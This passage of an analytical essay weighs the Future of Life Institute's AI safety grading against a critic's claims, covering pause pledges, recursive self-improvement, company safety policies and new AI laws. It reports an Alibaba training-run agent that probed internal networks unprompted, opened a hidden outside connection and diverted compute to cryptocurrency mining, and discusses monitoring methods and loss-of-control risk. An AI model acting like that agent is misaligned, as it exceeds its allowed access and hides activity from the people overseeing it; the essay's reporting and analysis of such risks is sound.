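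FLI's position is less consistent. The panel wants companies to treat the promise to pause as a unilateral red line. Yet Max Tegmark told Krishan that people inside the companies feel trapped, because competitors would overtake any company that stopped. He thinks the only lasting answer is binding standards for everyone. If he is right, Nong has a strong case that self-governance is inadequate, but companies also have good reason to refuse the unilateral pauses the panel wants.

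By June, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support one. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers would take effect only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify. Nobody had defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it could end.

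In September, China's government dismissed American technology leaders' calls for a slowdown as fear-mongering (Wilkins, 2026, *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*). That does not mean it would reject a treaty, but a pledge that depends on Chinese participation is unlikely to restrain anyone soon.

### Recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable successors. Nong told Krishan that the leading companies were pursuing it at an unprecedented rate, with AI agents that write and run code and delegate tasks to other agents. She said no company had "any concrete idea" of how to keep these models under human control. She thought a once hypothetical danger was becoming real.

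An incident in the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets shows that a model can pursue unwanted activity inside a company before anyone releases it. During a routine training run at Alibaba, an agent called ROME began probing internal networks without being told to. It opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. The company's firewall caught it, not the research team. The reviewers accepted that Alibaba had dealt with the problem properly. The incident was small, and the agent was not building a successor.

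The panel mostly shared Nong's concern. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement and risking an irreversible loss of control. Reviewers also criticised two of the industry's main technical approaches: interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, and chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". That is true, but detection can help prevent harm if someone has the authority and time to stop the model.

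The timing of outside testing is a particular weakness. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. Self-improvement would also begin inside the company, so a test that ends after internal use starts could come too late.

Nong's claim that companies have no concrete ideas is too strong. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate", which implies that there is a plan. Anthropic's published goals include keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff or models. These measures are specific, but the company lacks a convincing argument that they would be enough.

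Anthropic's policy has become weaker on this point. In the old version, Anthropic promised that once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had dropped this promise and raised the threshold to a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. At that point Anthropic commits only to pursuing its published goals, and recommends that the industry produce a "strong argument" about safety. This change supports Nong's case better than her own more sweeping statement does.

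### Developments since the interview

At the start of December 2026, the Summer edition was still the newest on the Future of Life Institute's home page. The panel has therefore not graded the companies on the events that followed.

One of them counts against Nong's prediction. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI did this without waiting for its competitors to do the same. But it held back only one model, continued development, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also set the standard and judged the result itself, so the outcome depended on its willingness to follow its own rules.

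Criticism of Anthropic spread well beyond FLI. On 18 November, shortly before the company sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a joint statement accusing Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Tegmark signed it, although the Index ranks Anthropic first. The two positions are compatible, since a company can lead its competitors and still be unsafe. The statement also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly" weakened its pledges, which is unfair because the company announced the new policy and published its reasons.

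Governments have begun to impose some of the outside control that Nong wants. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could check company claims that FLI has to take on trust.

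These duties concern disclosure, reporting and auditing. They do not set a danger level at which a company must stop, so they do not replace the pledges companies have withdrawn.

The federal government has already gone further in individual cases. In June the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since commissioned a report on AI risks and ordered work on incident reporting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has also given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Members of Congress have proposed three bills, none of which has become law, that would let a new regulator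 test advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.
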